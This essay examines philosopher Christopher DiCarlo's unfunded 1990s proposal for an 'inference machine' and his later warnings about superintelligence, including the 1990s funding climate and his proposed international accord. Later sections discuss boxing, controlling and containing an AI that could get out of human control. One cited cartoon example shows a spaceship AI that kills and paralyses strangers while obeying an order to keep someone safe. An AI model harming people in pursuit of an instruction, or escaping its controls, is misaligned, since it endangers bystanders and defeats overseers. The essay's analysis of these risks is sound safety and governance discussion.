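# Christopher DiCarlo's 1990s proposal for a reasoning AI system

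## What DiCarlo proposed in the 1990s and why it was not funded

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher whose books and public teaching are mostly about critical thinking. By his account, he also tried in the 1990s to win support for a large computer that would reason better than people do, especially about medical problems. He called the plan the OSTOK Project, after his "Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge", and called the computer an inference machine, meaning a system that draws conclusions from large bodies of information. He never got funding for the computer or built it.

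The profile *Christopher DiCarlo*, which promotes him as a speaker, lists a past research visit to Harvard's anthropology department, TV Ontario's prize for the best lecturer in the province and the title of Canada's Humanist of the Year. His best-known book, *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, is a guide to asking the right questions. In *Critical Thinking in a Post-Truth World of Alternative Facts*, a University of Toronto talk notice, DiCarlo (2018) claimed credit for the first pilot project in Canada to bring critical thinking into public education in Ontario. He is now a senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence Analysis, which studies AI risk and governance. His book *Building a God*, about the ethics of AI and the competition to control it, came out in January 2025.

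Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It is the "god" of DiCarlo's title. In The Second City's podcast episode *Christopher DiCarlo* (2025), he said that at this stage AI "becomes godlike" and that nobody knows whether people could control it. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit human values. An expert system is an older, less ambitious kind of program that answers questions in one field by applying rules taken from human specialists. In the 1990s, it was the obvious comparison for an inference machine.

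### Two tellings

DiCarlo described the project in an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for the Good Men Project, before the November 2024 US election. He had wanted to build a "big brain" that could cure cancer, beat Alzheimer's disease and work out what to do about climate change. He said the project did not go ahead because he "needed more financial or political backing in the nineties." He does not say there whom he asked or what they answered. He concluded that somebody would eventually build such a machine, and he drafted an international accord to govern it.

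DiCarlo gave a fuller account in a January 2025 interview with DataCamp, a company that teaches data and AI skills online. He said he approached funding agencies and deans at the universities where he taught, and that everybody told him it was a wonderful idea but nobody funded it.

The two accounts are largely consistent. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that he lacked financial and political backing, and the DataCamp account adds that deans and agencies praised him but gave him no money. The DataCamp account doesn't mention politicians, however. He may have had in mind the draft accord, which would have needed governments, or he may have been speaking broadly. The word "more" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that he had some backing and ran out, or that he had none. Because this was a spoken remark, its exact wording can't support much more interpretation.

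Neither account includes anything a third person could check. DiCarlo doesn't name a university, dean, agency or politician, or give a specific year or sum of money. His biographies don't help much in identifying the deans. The Secular Policy Institute lists the University of Toronto, Ryerson University and Sheridan College as places where he taught, but that list dates from after his 2011 book and doesn't show where he worked in the 1990s.

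Both accounts come from the same man within a short period, around the publication of a book on AI, so the second should not count as confirmation of the first, either.

### What funders were paying for

The detailed evidence on how funders of the time saw reasoning machines comes from the United States. The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, traces the expert system back to a handful of university projects. The important one for medicine was MYCIN, a program built at Stanford between 1972 and 1980 to help physicians diagnose infectious blood diseases from clinical symptoms. Its builders kept the rules containing the medical knowledge separate from the "inference engine" that applied them. Software companies later sold such engines as empty shells, to which customers could add rules for other fields. So when DiCarlo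 sought funding, a program that could draw inferences in one area of medicine had existed for at least a decade.

Companies bought expert systems heavily in the 1980s, and many reported good returns. Others found the programs "brittle", in the AI pioneer John McCarthy's word, because a small advance in knowledge or a change in practice could leave a system obsolete or too narrow to use. By 1985, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had called expert systems the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research, but had also found weaknesses in them that only "fundamental breakthroughs" would cure. According to the history magazine American Heritage, most industrial applications of AI in the decade failed, and in 1989 the Pentagon dropped a project to build a "smart truck" that could drive itself.

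There was money for AI in the 1990s, according to figures collected by the National Research Council, so DiCarlo does not seem to have asked at a hopeless time. Late in the decade, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and the North American market for them was worth roughly $250 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provided most of the US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s and was still funding speech recognition on a large scale well into the 1990s.

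But DARPA had moved its funding from open-ended research at a few favoured universities to applied work with military uses, and from the end of the 1960s its managers wanted interim reports and tangible results. In speech recognition, it held yearly evaluations in which every team worked on the same carefully designed tasks. Companies bought expert systems for even narrower purposes, often to capture the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire. A general reasoning machine meant to work on problems as different as cancer and the climate had no natural buyer.

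There is less evidence for Canada, where DiCarlo presumably sought most of his funding. Some money for AI certainly existed there. Toronto Life reports that Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 to take a post connected with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. But the institute was supporting an academic who already worked in the field, while DiCarlo was a newcomer with a plan for a machine.

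Sheila McIlraith's career is closer to DiCarlo's case because she worked on knowledge representation and reasoning, which involves putting knowledge into a form from which a computer can draw conclusions. According to Toronto Global, which promotes the region to investors, she finished her doctorate and left for California in the late 1990s, as many in her cohort did. Within ten months, Stanford had hired her as a research scientist. She returned after Canada increased its funding for computer science and AI in the early 2000s. Since a trained specialist in machine reasoning found better prospects abroad, a philosopher with a much larger plan probably struggled to raise money in Canada.

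The increase cannot have reached everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who worked in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s and later co-founded OpenAI, told Toronto Life that the group were outsiders in those years, and the magazine describes jobs and funding in AI as scarce. All of this is background to DiCarlo's failure to get funding, and no source connects it with any decision by a dean or an agency about the OSTOK Project.

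### Praise without money

People who liked DiCarlo's idea probably did not fund it because of its cost, doubts that it could work, and doubts about DiCarlo himself. His own explanation, that he lacked backing, mostly restates the fact that the project was not funded.

He gives no price for the machine, but a comparison can suggest the scale. In 1971, according to the National Research Council, DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a program for understanding continuous speech. The official in charge wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. One system came close to that target and may have passed it, but after a dispute over the testing, DARPA ended the program without funding the planned second stage. A computer meant to reason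 better than people about disease would surely have cost more. A dean could have offered some time, some space or a letter of support, but very little towards the machine itself. Cost alone might be enough to explain the deans' response, but it explains less about funding agencies, whose purpose is to pay for expensive research.

A funding agency would have asked whether the machine could work. MYCIN took eight years and covered one group of infections. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, took almost ten. Both succeeded by staying narrow, and their commercial descendants were criticized for being unable to do anything broader. Anyone proposing a general inference machine in the 1990s needed to explain how it would overcome this limitation. In the Jacobsen interview, DiCarlo vividly recalls the machine's purpose but does not mention a technical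 plan for building it.

Another consideration is who was asking. Vague and ambitious proposals about machine intelligence had been funded before. In the best-known case, McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics, asked the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955 to fund a summer of work on the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The foundation's officers were sceptical and pressed him to widen the group, but eventually granted $7,500. The National Research Council gives much of the credit to one co-applicant, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saying that McCarthy would not have commanded the same attention without him.

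A background in philosophy did not rule out funding either. Bruce Buchanan had recently finished a doctorate in philosophy when he helped start DENDRAL, which had an early grant from NASA. But his partners were Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist. DiCarlo tells his story in the first person singular and mentions no partner in computing or medicine.

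These precedents are American and decades older than DiCarlo's attempt, so they can only suggest that doubts about the machine would have been hard to separate from doubts about him. A technical partner would have lent him credibility, and would probably have narrowed the project to a single disease or a single kind of data, which an agency could have judged and perhaps funded.

DiCarlo may never have formally applied for funding. When he says he approached agencies, he could mean that he filed applications or only that he had conversations. He reports that people called the idea wonderful, but he does not report a decision. If he never submitted a costed plan, the praise committed nobody to anything, and nobody had to judge cost, feasibility or standing. His account is equally compatible with a series of formal rejections. The project went unfunded, but he has not supplied evidence that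 funders considered it and turned it down.

### How far back the record goes

The account depends entirely on DiCarlo's memory of events at least 25 years before he described them. No proposal, application or letter from the 1990s has been found so far, nor any recollection from the people he approached. Neither the profile *Christopher DiCarlo* nor the biography printed above the Jacobsen interview mentions the OSTOK Project, but this means little because people seldom list unfunded projects. His imprecision about dates is a greater concern. In the Jacobsen interview, he says that "a few years ago" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came out with "ChatGPT-3". No product had that name, and ChatGPT was then less than two years old. He may also be imprecise about which years he means by "the nineties".

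The earliest known record of the project is a podcast episode from the Centre for Inquiry Canada, a humanist charity. The episode notes, *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity?* (Payne, 2022), date it to 24 August 2022. DiCarlo and the host, Leslie Rosenblood, discussed how AI might help humanity through the OSTOK project and how to avoid a "robotic apocalypse". ChatGPT appeared three months later, so DiCarlo did not invent the project in response to it. He was also already discussing the dangers of AI before ChatGPT, which he now credits with drawing him back to the subject.

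The notes do less for the 1990s date. They describe OSTOK as one of the ways in which AI might help people in future, with no hint that it was an old plan or a failed one. Language models were also in the news well before ChatGPT: OpenAI had released GPT-3, the model that DiCarlo was perhaps thinking of, in 2020. A sceptic could suppose that he came up with the idea then. (The page carries a second date, in July 2026, which probably marks an edit, so its wording might not be exactly that of 2022.)

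DiCarlo had some reason to tell the story when he did, because he was publishing a book in which he asks readers to trust him on AI, and an interest going back to the 1990s makes him look less like a latecomer. But it would be a strange story to make up for that purpose, since he claims no invention and no following, only an idea that people praised but did not fund. It is plausible that he proposed such an idea to colleagues in the 1990s, and nothing contradicts it.

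A dated grant application would show when DiCarlo proposed the machine, and a reply to it might well show why he got no money. Universities and funding agencies keep old files, but without the name of a university or agency, there is no particular archive to search.

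## A machine that draws better inferences than people

To infer is to draw a new conclusion from things already known. A doctor makes an inference when concluding from a cough and an X-ray that a patient has pneumonia. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that he wanted a machine "better at making inferences than humans", and he has called it an "electronic scientist". It would take in medical and other data and find connections that people had missed.

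OSTOK was also meant for uses outside medicine. *Building a God*, Bernstein's write-up of a talk that DiCarlo gave to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara, apparently in late 2025, describes it as a process to help legislators. It would make inferences that people fail to make about problems such as world hunger and cancer. Bernstein adds that DiCarlo was working on his PhD at the time of the proposal and met people in politics as well as academia, so the "political backing" he told Jacobsen he lacked may have meant support from people in politics.

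DiCarlo thinks of genius in the same terms. He told Jacobsen that geniuses "see connections that we've never seen before." According to the notes to the podcast Keen On America, his book similarly describes AI overtaking human intelligence by making unprecedented inferences and connections. In the Santa Barbara talk, one question he wanted answered was why Canadians have the highest rate of bowel cancer, but Denmark, Norway and several other European countries have higher rates. The error may have been DiCarlo's or Bernstein's. Either way, a machine that accepted the premise would try to explain something false.

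There are also many unnoticed connections, most of them worthless. A list of 10,000 diseases, drugs, foods and genes contains about 50 million possible pairs, and nobody has ever considered most of them. A program could print them all in an afternoon. The hard part is picking out the few that are both true and useful, and a genius presumably differs from a crank mainly in this ability. To be "better" than people, the machine has to be better at this selection, although DiCarlo talks mostly about seeing connections.

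### Fish oil and cold fingers

Work by Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, illustrates the idea, though the example is not DiCarlo's. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes narrow too much, and the skin turns white and numb. *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986) compared two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood (its resistance to flowing), and the other that people with Raynaud's tend to have blood of raised viscosity. Together, the findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but the two groups of researchers took little notice of each other, and no paper had stated this.

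Published work had already reported the first two steps of this inference, that fish oil lowers blood viscosity and that Raynaud's patients have high blood viscosity. The third step, that fish oil should make the attacks rarer or milder, was a guess because it assumed that high viscosity helps to cause them. High viscosity could equally be a result of the disease or merely accompany it, in which case thinning the blood would not prevent or ease the attacks. Swanson had a second argument of the same form, since fish oil also makes blood platelets less likely to clump and the patients' platelets clump more easily than usual. This made the hypothesis more plausible, but only a trial could show whether it was true.

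In *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not linked to another disease, those taking fish oil had a median time of about 31 minutes before an attack, in which the fingers turn white, and this rose to about 47 minutes after six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's was linked to another disease did not get this benefit. The hypothesis therefore held for some patients in one small trial.

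Any doctor could follow Swanson's reasoning in a minute, but nobody had read both sets of papers. Computers have an obvious advantage at reading that widely. In the 1990s, the decade when DiCarlo was looking for backers, Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser built a modest program called Arrowsmith to find such missed connections. It listed the terms that two bodies of literature had in common and left the user to judge which were meaningful.

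### Telescopes and big brains

DiCarlo explains his ambition by comparing the machine to scientific instruments. He told Jacobsen that people build telescopes to see far away and microscopes to see small things, and asked, "Why aren't we building big brains to think better than humans ever could?" The comparison makes the plan sound less strange, because people already accept instruments that extend their eyesight. With microscopes, physicians found causes of disease that they could never have seen with the naked eye. If human reasoning also has limits, it is reasonable to want an instrument that goes beyond them.

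But people could check a telescope by pointing it at a ship on the horizon, making out the flag, and waiting for the ship to come into harbour. Once it had proved reliable on things they could go and see, they had some reason to trust what it showed of the Moon.

Early telescope users still had to interpret what they saw. American Scientist's *Learning to See* contrasts Galileo with Thomas Harriot, who lived in England, where the mathematics of perspective had not yet arrived. Galileo probably knew it from his artist friends. When he saw pinpricks of light near the edge of the Moon's shadow, he understood that they were mountaintops catching the sunrise. Galileo did this reasoning himself, whereas an inference machine would do it for its users, and anyone who couldn't follow the machine's reasoning would need another way to check it.

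People can sometimes check an argument that they could not have found, as when a mathematician goes through a long proof line by line without having had the idea for it. In his "ABCs" of critical thinking (argument, biases and context), DiCarlo teaches students to ask whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. People can ask the same about a machine's conclusion if the machine states its premises. According to Bernstein, DiCarlo considers it a harm of AI that people cannot see how a system reaches its answers (the "black box" problem), but he also says that AI can now explain an answer through a chain of reasoning. Such an explanation helps, but it can leave out what actually led the system to its answer.

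In other cases people can ignore the reasoning and test the result. DiCarlo's talk gave a good example, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. No biologist can do this by thought alone, but a laboratory can determine the shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. Bernstein reports that finding a single structure used to take months or years, and that the number of known structures has risen from 194,000 to more than 200 million, largely thanks to AlphaFold. Most of these are predictions that nobody has tested individually. Biologists trust them because the program did well on proteins that laboratories had examined, much as the ship gave people a reason to trust what the telescope showed of the Moon.

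Advice to legislators is much harder to check. A country cannot both adopt a policy and not adopt it to compare the results. Those results may take decades to appear, and people will disagree about whether they are good. If the machine recommended a tax for reasons that no economist could follow, a parliament would have to take the recommendation on trust or ignore it. DiCarlo's comparison with the telescope is weakest for advising legislators, the use that Bernstein mentions first.

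### The missing design

The project took its name from the Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge, which should explain how the machine would reason, but the accounts of the project don't explain the theory. Payne mentions it only as the project's title, and Bernstein names it and then describes the machine's purpose. Perhaps the theory arranges knowledge in layers, like those of an onion, but that is a guess based only on the name.

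DiCarlo also does not specify the machine's architecture. In the 1990s, a builder could have taken one of two very different approaches, writing rules for the machine by hand or trying to make it learn from examples. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that there are now three camps on how to reach AGI. One wants more computing power and data, another wants to give AI a body so that it can experience space and time, and the third expects many separate systems to share what they learn. He said nobody knows which will succeed, and he did not place his own machine in any of them.

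He describes the data just as vaguely. "Medical and other data" could mean journal articles, hospital records or both, and in the 1990s many hospitals still kept their records on paper. In his talk, DiCarlo suggested that developers might train AI only on material vetted for accuracy instead of on the whole internet. The same policy would have helped an inference machine, but vetting medical data is an enormous job. He doesn't specify any hardware either, and nobody could have worked out what the machine would need without first choosing an architecture.

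### Expert systems and Cyc

The expert systems of the time could apply specialists' rules more consistently than a tired physician and occasionally reached conclusions their designers had not foreseen, but they could not use facts outside those rules. A program with complete rules about Raynaud's but none about fish oil could not have produced Swanson's hypothesis.

Cyc was closer to the breadth DiCarlo wanted. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat said he and his colleagues had built many kinds of AI program and "kept hitting the very same brick wall." The programs did well at first and then failed because they had no general knowledge of the world. Cyc's staff therefore wrote such knowledge in formal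 logic, from which a computer can derive conclusions mechanically. For example, they wrote that if somebody turns a full coffee cup upside down, the contents fall out.

Cyc's staff worked out what they needed to write down by studying what writers leave unsaid. Suppose someone reads that Fred Smith robbed a bank, and in the next sentence that he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. The reader assumes, without noticing, that he was arrested, tried and convicted. Cyc could do the same only if somebody had already written down how robberies, police and courts work.

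At the start, Lenat asked about half a dozen leading researchers how many rules this would take. They used different methods, one starting from the number of things a child could have memorized by the age of ten, but all estimated around a million. It took tens of millions. Lenat had also expected the work to take one or two hundred person-years, and it took a couple of thousand. A general inference machine built on hand-written knowledge could have needed a similar amount of work. A consortium of American companies, formed out of fear of Japanese competition in computing, still took on Cyc, and US government agencies later funded it. A general reasoning machine could therefore attract money, at least when a Stanford professor proposed it at the right time.

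Cyc's builders also ran into a problem that DiCarlo's machine would have faced. A program that uses standard logic can prove any statement from a single contradiction. Lenat said his team needed about five years to accept that they could not make all of Cyc consistent. They divided its knowledge into separate contexts, each internally consistent. Medical papers often contradict one another, so an "electronic scientist" that read them all would have needed a similar arrangement or a way to weigh one paper against another.

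DiCarlo wanted conclusions that nobody had reached, but to get them he would have needed a good deal of the common knowledge that Lenat wanted to record. For example, Swanson's inference makes sense only to a reader who also knows that thick blood flows poorly through narrow vessels and that people can swallow fish oil without much harm.

### Diagnoses and cures

In diagnosis, AI now does roughly what DiCarlo wanted. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2025) describes exercises based on hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, in which a doctor or AI system has to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of them at its best setting, while practising physicians averaged about 20%.

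The physicians had to work without the reference materials they would have used in a real clinic, so the gap probably overstates the system's lead over ordinary medical practice. Still, by DiCarlo's definition, the system makes better inferences than people. But diagnosis matches a patient to a known disease. DiCarlo also wanted his proposed machine to cure cancer and beat Alzheimer's disease, which would require new medical discoveries.

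He seems to have assumed that cures are missing mainly because nobody has made the right connection. Swanson's case counts against this, since his connection was only a hypothesis until somebody tested it on patients, and it held for only some of them. If a machine produced thousands of such hypotheses, researchers would still have to run a very large number of experiments to test them.

DiCarlo could fairly reply that a good enough inference machine would rank the hypotheses, throw out the weak ones and design quicker experiments for the rest, but somebody would still have to run those experiments. Three years passed between Swanson's paper and the published trial, even though the trial needed only 32 people and some capsules. A treatment meant to prevent Alzheimer's has to be tested on far more people, and researchers have to wait years to see who develops the disease.

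Better inferences would not remove the main obstacle to solving some of the other problems on DiCarlo's list. Scientists already know what is warming the climate, and much of the difficulty is deciding who should pay to stop it. Hunger often results from war and poverty, whose effects on the food supply are well understood. In the 2022 podcast that Payne produced, DiCarlo and the host soon found that the hardest question was what people would want a perfectly functioning AI to do. A machine could work out the consequences of each answer, but people would still have to choose an answer.

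In January 2025, DiCarlo said he hoped AI would become the machine he had always wanted to build. AI has come close to that for difficult diagnoses. Curing cancer or Alzheimer's would also require laboratories, patients and years of trials, which he doesn't mention when he describes the plan.

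## From the failed proposal to warnings about AI risk

When DiCarlo could not raise money for his inference machine, he did not conclude that nobody would build one. He told Jacobsen that he still realized "somebody would eventually build this thing", and that whoever did so would need some way to keep it safe. His warnings about AI today rest on much the same reasoning. He doesn't set it out as a formal argument, but the steps seem to be these:

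1. People can build a machine that reasons better than they do.
2. Such a machine would be so valuable that many companies and governments have a reason to build it first.
3. So somebody will build it.
4. Nobody knows whether people could align, control or contain it.
5. So the rules for it must come before the machine does.

### Whether anyone can build it

DiCarlo's main evidence is that AI sceptics have repeatedly been wrong. He says people claimed a computer would never be very good at chess, and then one beat Garry Kasparov. They said the same about the quiz show Jeopardy! and then the board game Go, and computers won at those too. He expects this pattern to continue if developers keep adding computing power and data, though he admits that nobody knows whether this will be enough for AGI.

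Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, and that no mathematical model of so complex a system can run on a computer. Even if that is true, it rules out AGI only if a machine has to model the brain to match it. The computer that beat Kasparov at chess had no model of his brain. Conversation, unlike chess, has no fixed rules, and the philosopher Ernie Lepore wrote in an endorsement of the book that every dialogue is different, so patterns taken from old ones never work in new ones. But chatbots now hold conversations on subjects that nobody has discussed before, which suggests that such patterns sometimes do work.

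The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a narrower claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence. Even if he is right, people could still build the machine at some point, which is all DiCarlo claims in the first step of his argument. But it would cast doubt on DiCarlo's view that very powerful AI is just a few years away, since DiCarlo names both companies among the leaders of the race.

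DiCarlo also conflates two kinds of machine. AI already does part of what he wanted from his inference machine, such as predicting protein shapes, and few people fear losing control of a program that does that. The machine he warns about could outwit the people in charge of it. Success with the first kind makes the second more plausible, but it is far from proof that anyone can build it.

### Why somebody would

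DiCarlo badly wanted the machine himself, but he wanted it for the cures, and someone who only wants a cure for cancer should be delighted if anyone else finds it. A race needs a prize that goes to the winner, and DiCarlo suggests several in the interview with Jacobsen: companies want to beat their competitors, governments fear China, and the men who run technology companies want to be remembered as pioneers. He compares AI to King Kong and says each of them may believe he has it safely in chains.

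DiCarlo next infers from the machine's value that somebody will certainly build it. His own failure makes this step harder to defend. By his account, everyone thought the idea was wonderful, but the proposal still failed because the machine was unaffordable and nobody knew how to build it. He can reply that he only said "eventually", but then he needs a reason to think that these obstacles would be overcome.

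He gives "Information Theory" as the reason. The term usually refers to the mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948, which measures information by the uncertainty that a message removes. The result of tossing a fair coin gives one bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the result gives only about 0.47 bits on average, because it is easier to guess. Shannon also proved that every noisy telephone line or radio link has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages almost without error. His proof showed that codes approaching this rate were possible, but not how to make practical ones, and engineers did not publish any that came close until 1993. The mathematics gave no way to predict who would find such codes, when they would find them, or whether anyone would try.

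As a philosopher, DiCarlo may have had another theory in mind. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) identified the information in a signal with the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. For example, tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the tree adds one each year. This theory might help explain how a computer could gain knowledge from medical data, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to fund the computer.

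DiCarlo probably meant the phrase, since he was still using it a year later. The notes to The Good Question Podcast (2025) mention "the hidden implications of information theory" and the importance of the "relation of systems" for understanding superintelligence, but explain neither. Perhaps he means that knowledge spreads and accumulates until somebody puts the pieces together. That would be a claim about history, and some examples support it. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day.

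People have also refrained from doing things they probably could have done. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, although most of his profession opposed such work, and he went to prison for it. There is far more money in AI than in either cloning or embryo editing, so restraint should be harder. I think DiCarlo's conclusion is likely if nobody intervenes, but not inevitable.

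### What an accord could do about the inevitable

In its description of *Building a God*, DiCarlo's publisher calls AI's overtaking of human intelligence a destiny that seems "not just possible, but inevitable", yet also recommends robust global governance. An agreement cannot prevent the machine if somebody will build it whatever anyone does.

The two are compatible if the date, the builder and the precautions are still undecided. Fires are inevitable in a large city, but building codes greatly reduce how many people die in them. A few years' delay could give researchers time to work on alignment, and it matters whether the first builder is a careful laboratory with inspectors on site or an army working in secret.

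Besides good safety rules, DiCarlo wants an authority that can "pull the plug" on a project that goes too far. An authority that can stop one project can presumably stop the next, so the machine would be built only if the authority gave up or missed a project. Nate Soares, whom Jon Bateman interviewed for the Carnegie Endowment, takes the possibility of preventing it seriously enough to call for a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. DiCarlo doesn't say whether the authority should ever stop development altogether.

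Calling superintelligence inevitable can also do harm. A company that believes somebody will build it anyway has an excuse to build it first, and voters who believe the same have little reason to press for a treaty. DiCarlo would lose nothing by saying instead that somebody will build it unless governments act, which is easier to defend and gives people a better reason to act.

### Align, control, contain

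DiCarlo presents three lines of defence, each for use if the one before it fails: alignment, control and containment. If people can't achieve alignment, they may still be able to control the machine by boxing it in so that it can't do harm, either on its own or in human hands. If it gets out anyway, they may be able to contain it by limiting how far it goes. He uses the last two terms loosely, and they overlap, since a box is a means of containment.

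DiCarlo illustrates misalignment with an episode of the cartoon Rick and Morty, in which Rick leaves a girl called Summer in his spaceship and orders the ship to keep her safe. A stranger bangs on the hull, and the ship kills him. Summer tells it not to do that again, so it paralyses the next person. The ship obeys every order, but the result is still horrible because nobody can list in advance everything it should not do.

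DiCarlo planned to box his own machine in the 1990s. He says he always intended to make it impossible to hack from outside and to prevent it from getting out. This was more realistic then, when he could have imagined one large computer in a locked room. Companies now connect their AI systems to the internet and sell access to as many people as possible. Even a sealed machine would have to give its users answers, and if they acted on advice they couldn't check, the machine would affect the world through them.

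Another precaution DiCarlo describes is to keep each system narrow. One system might plan the best trip to California and be unable to do anything else. He calls such systems "AGI angels" and worries that people will tire of dealing with many angels and want one god. He knows that wish firsthand, because he once wanted a single machine for many unrelated problems.

He says "nobody knows" whether any of these defences would hold. He also cites estimates of a 5% to 20% chance of harm to humankind, and says that even 5% should be enough to make people act. These figures are opinions, and he does not say whose they are or exactly what harm they cover. Still, his argument does not need an exact number, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5%.

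Delaying superintelligence as a precaution could also delay the cures DiCarlo wanted. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if a superintelligence would cure it, a delay could lead to many deaths. DiCarlo doesn't weigh this harm in the interview. It is probably smaller than it looks, because new treatments would need years of trials anyway, and developers could keep building narrow medical systems in the meantime.

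The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Building a God* considered DiCarlo hyperbolic for ranking the control of AI above climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. The reviewer also objected to his suggestion that an AGI might gain consciousness and disobey its programmed ethics "by means unspecified". That complaint is fair, but his argument doesn't require consciousness, since the spaceship causes harm by following its instructions. The reviewer agreed with him that people who propose to program "human values" into AI have to say whose values count, but found that he offered nothing better.

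If alignment, control and containment are all uncertain, it makes sense to write rules early. People usually write safety rules after accidents, but DiCarlo argues against waiting because with AI "you don't get a second chance". That is true of an accident that ends human control, though people would have time to learn from smaller failures. The case for having every rule ready in advance therefore depends on the worst accident coming with little warning.

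### The draft accord

DiCarlo says he drafted his accord in the 1990s for the UN or "some independent organization" to develop. Everybody would take part, and a registry would record who was building what, and where. The parties would have to be transparent and accountable to one another, and an enforcement body could punish any company, agency or country that went "too far too fast".

No published text of the draft is known, and DiCarlo may have added some of these details later. He moves from what he drafted then to what "we need" now within a couple of sentences. In his summary, he doesn't say how powerful a computer would have to be before its owner had to register it, who would inspect it, or what the punishment would be.

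The power to punish matters most because cooperation on AI is, as DiCarlo said on the Second City podcast, a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better by cooperating but a "single defector could ruin it". Suppose two countries each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. With a penalty of 3 for racing, each does better by holding back. A country that races alone now scores 2, when holding back would score 3. If both race, each scores minus 2, when holding back would score 0. DiCarlo's own remedy on the podcast, that people must "grow up super-fast", doesn't change the scores.

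His warnings could change these scores, however. If racing would probably produce a machine that nobody controls, a country that races alone can expect much less than 5. If its score is 2, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, even without a penalty. Persuading leaders that winning the race would leave them worse off is therefore useful, but it won't work on a leader who is sure he can control the machine.

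In 2025 DiCarlo was recommending "Geneva Conventions" for AI or something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the podcast host Mitch Joel. The Geneva Conventions are rules for the conduct of war and rely mostly on countries to prosecute offenders. The IAEA is closer to his draft, because countries declare their nuclear material to it and its inspectors check. But it cannot fine anyone or shut down a weapons programme. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. The IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. DiCarlo doubts that the UN could enforce rules on AI, but the IAEA depends on the UN for enforcement.

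Inspectors also need something to count. DiCarlo notes that governments can track uranium and plutonium. Asking whether they could also track advanced chips, which Nvidia designs and factories in Taiwan make, he answers "maybe yes, maybe no." Chips are at least physical objects made in a small number of factories. In the 1990s, nobody knew what sort of computer an inference machine would need, so a registry would have had to rely largely on honest reporting.

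By December 2026, parts of such a system exist, but only within particular countries or the European Union, and no international body can punish a country for building AI recklessly. In the US, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that each would let the US government block dangerous models, and that one would let it limit how fast capabilities grow, which is very close to DiCarlo's "too far too fast". The EU AI Act, which is in law, comes closest to his draft because developers of the most powerful general models have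 to notify the European Commission, which can fine them. But the Act applies to companies doing business in the EU and exempts military uses.

### Back to AI after ChatGPT

DiCarlo had planned to spend the rest of his career promoting critical thinking. Then, he told Jacobsen, "that darn Sam Altman came up with ChatGPT", and he and others decided that very powerful AI was about four years away instead of at least 40. This "nudged" him back to AI. He had discussed AI's dangers on a podcast a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so its release probably increased his sense of urgency more than his interest.

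DiCarlo expected "a very powerful form of AI super computation" within four years of ChatGPT's release. That period ended in November 2026, but the prediction is too vague to judge right or wrong.

He now describes his job at Convergence Analysis as banging a gong as loudly as possible, because people have a right to know what companies are building and to vote accordingly. In 2024 he guessed that only about 400 people were doing this kind of work. In 2025 he took the message to general audiences, as in a WBUR radio interview listed for 25 April in *Ask the ethicist* (Currier, 2025), and to industrial research managers. In *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025), he argues that private industry is speeding towards AGI without adequate oversight and that technologists need training in ethics.

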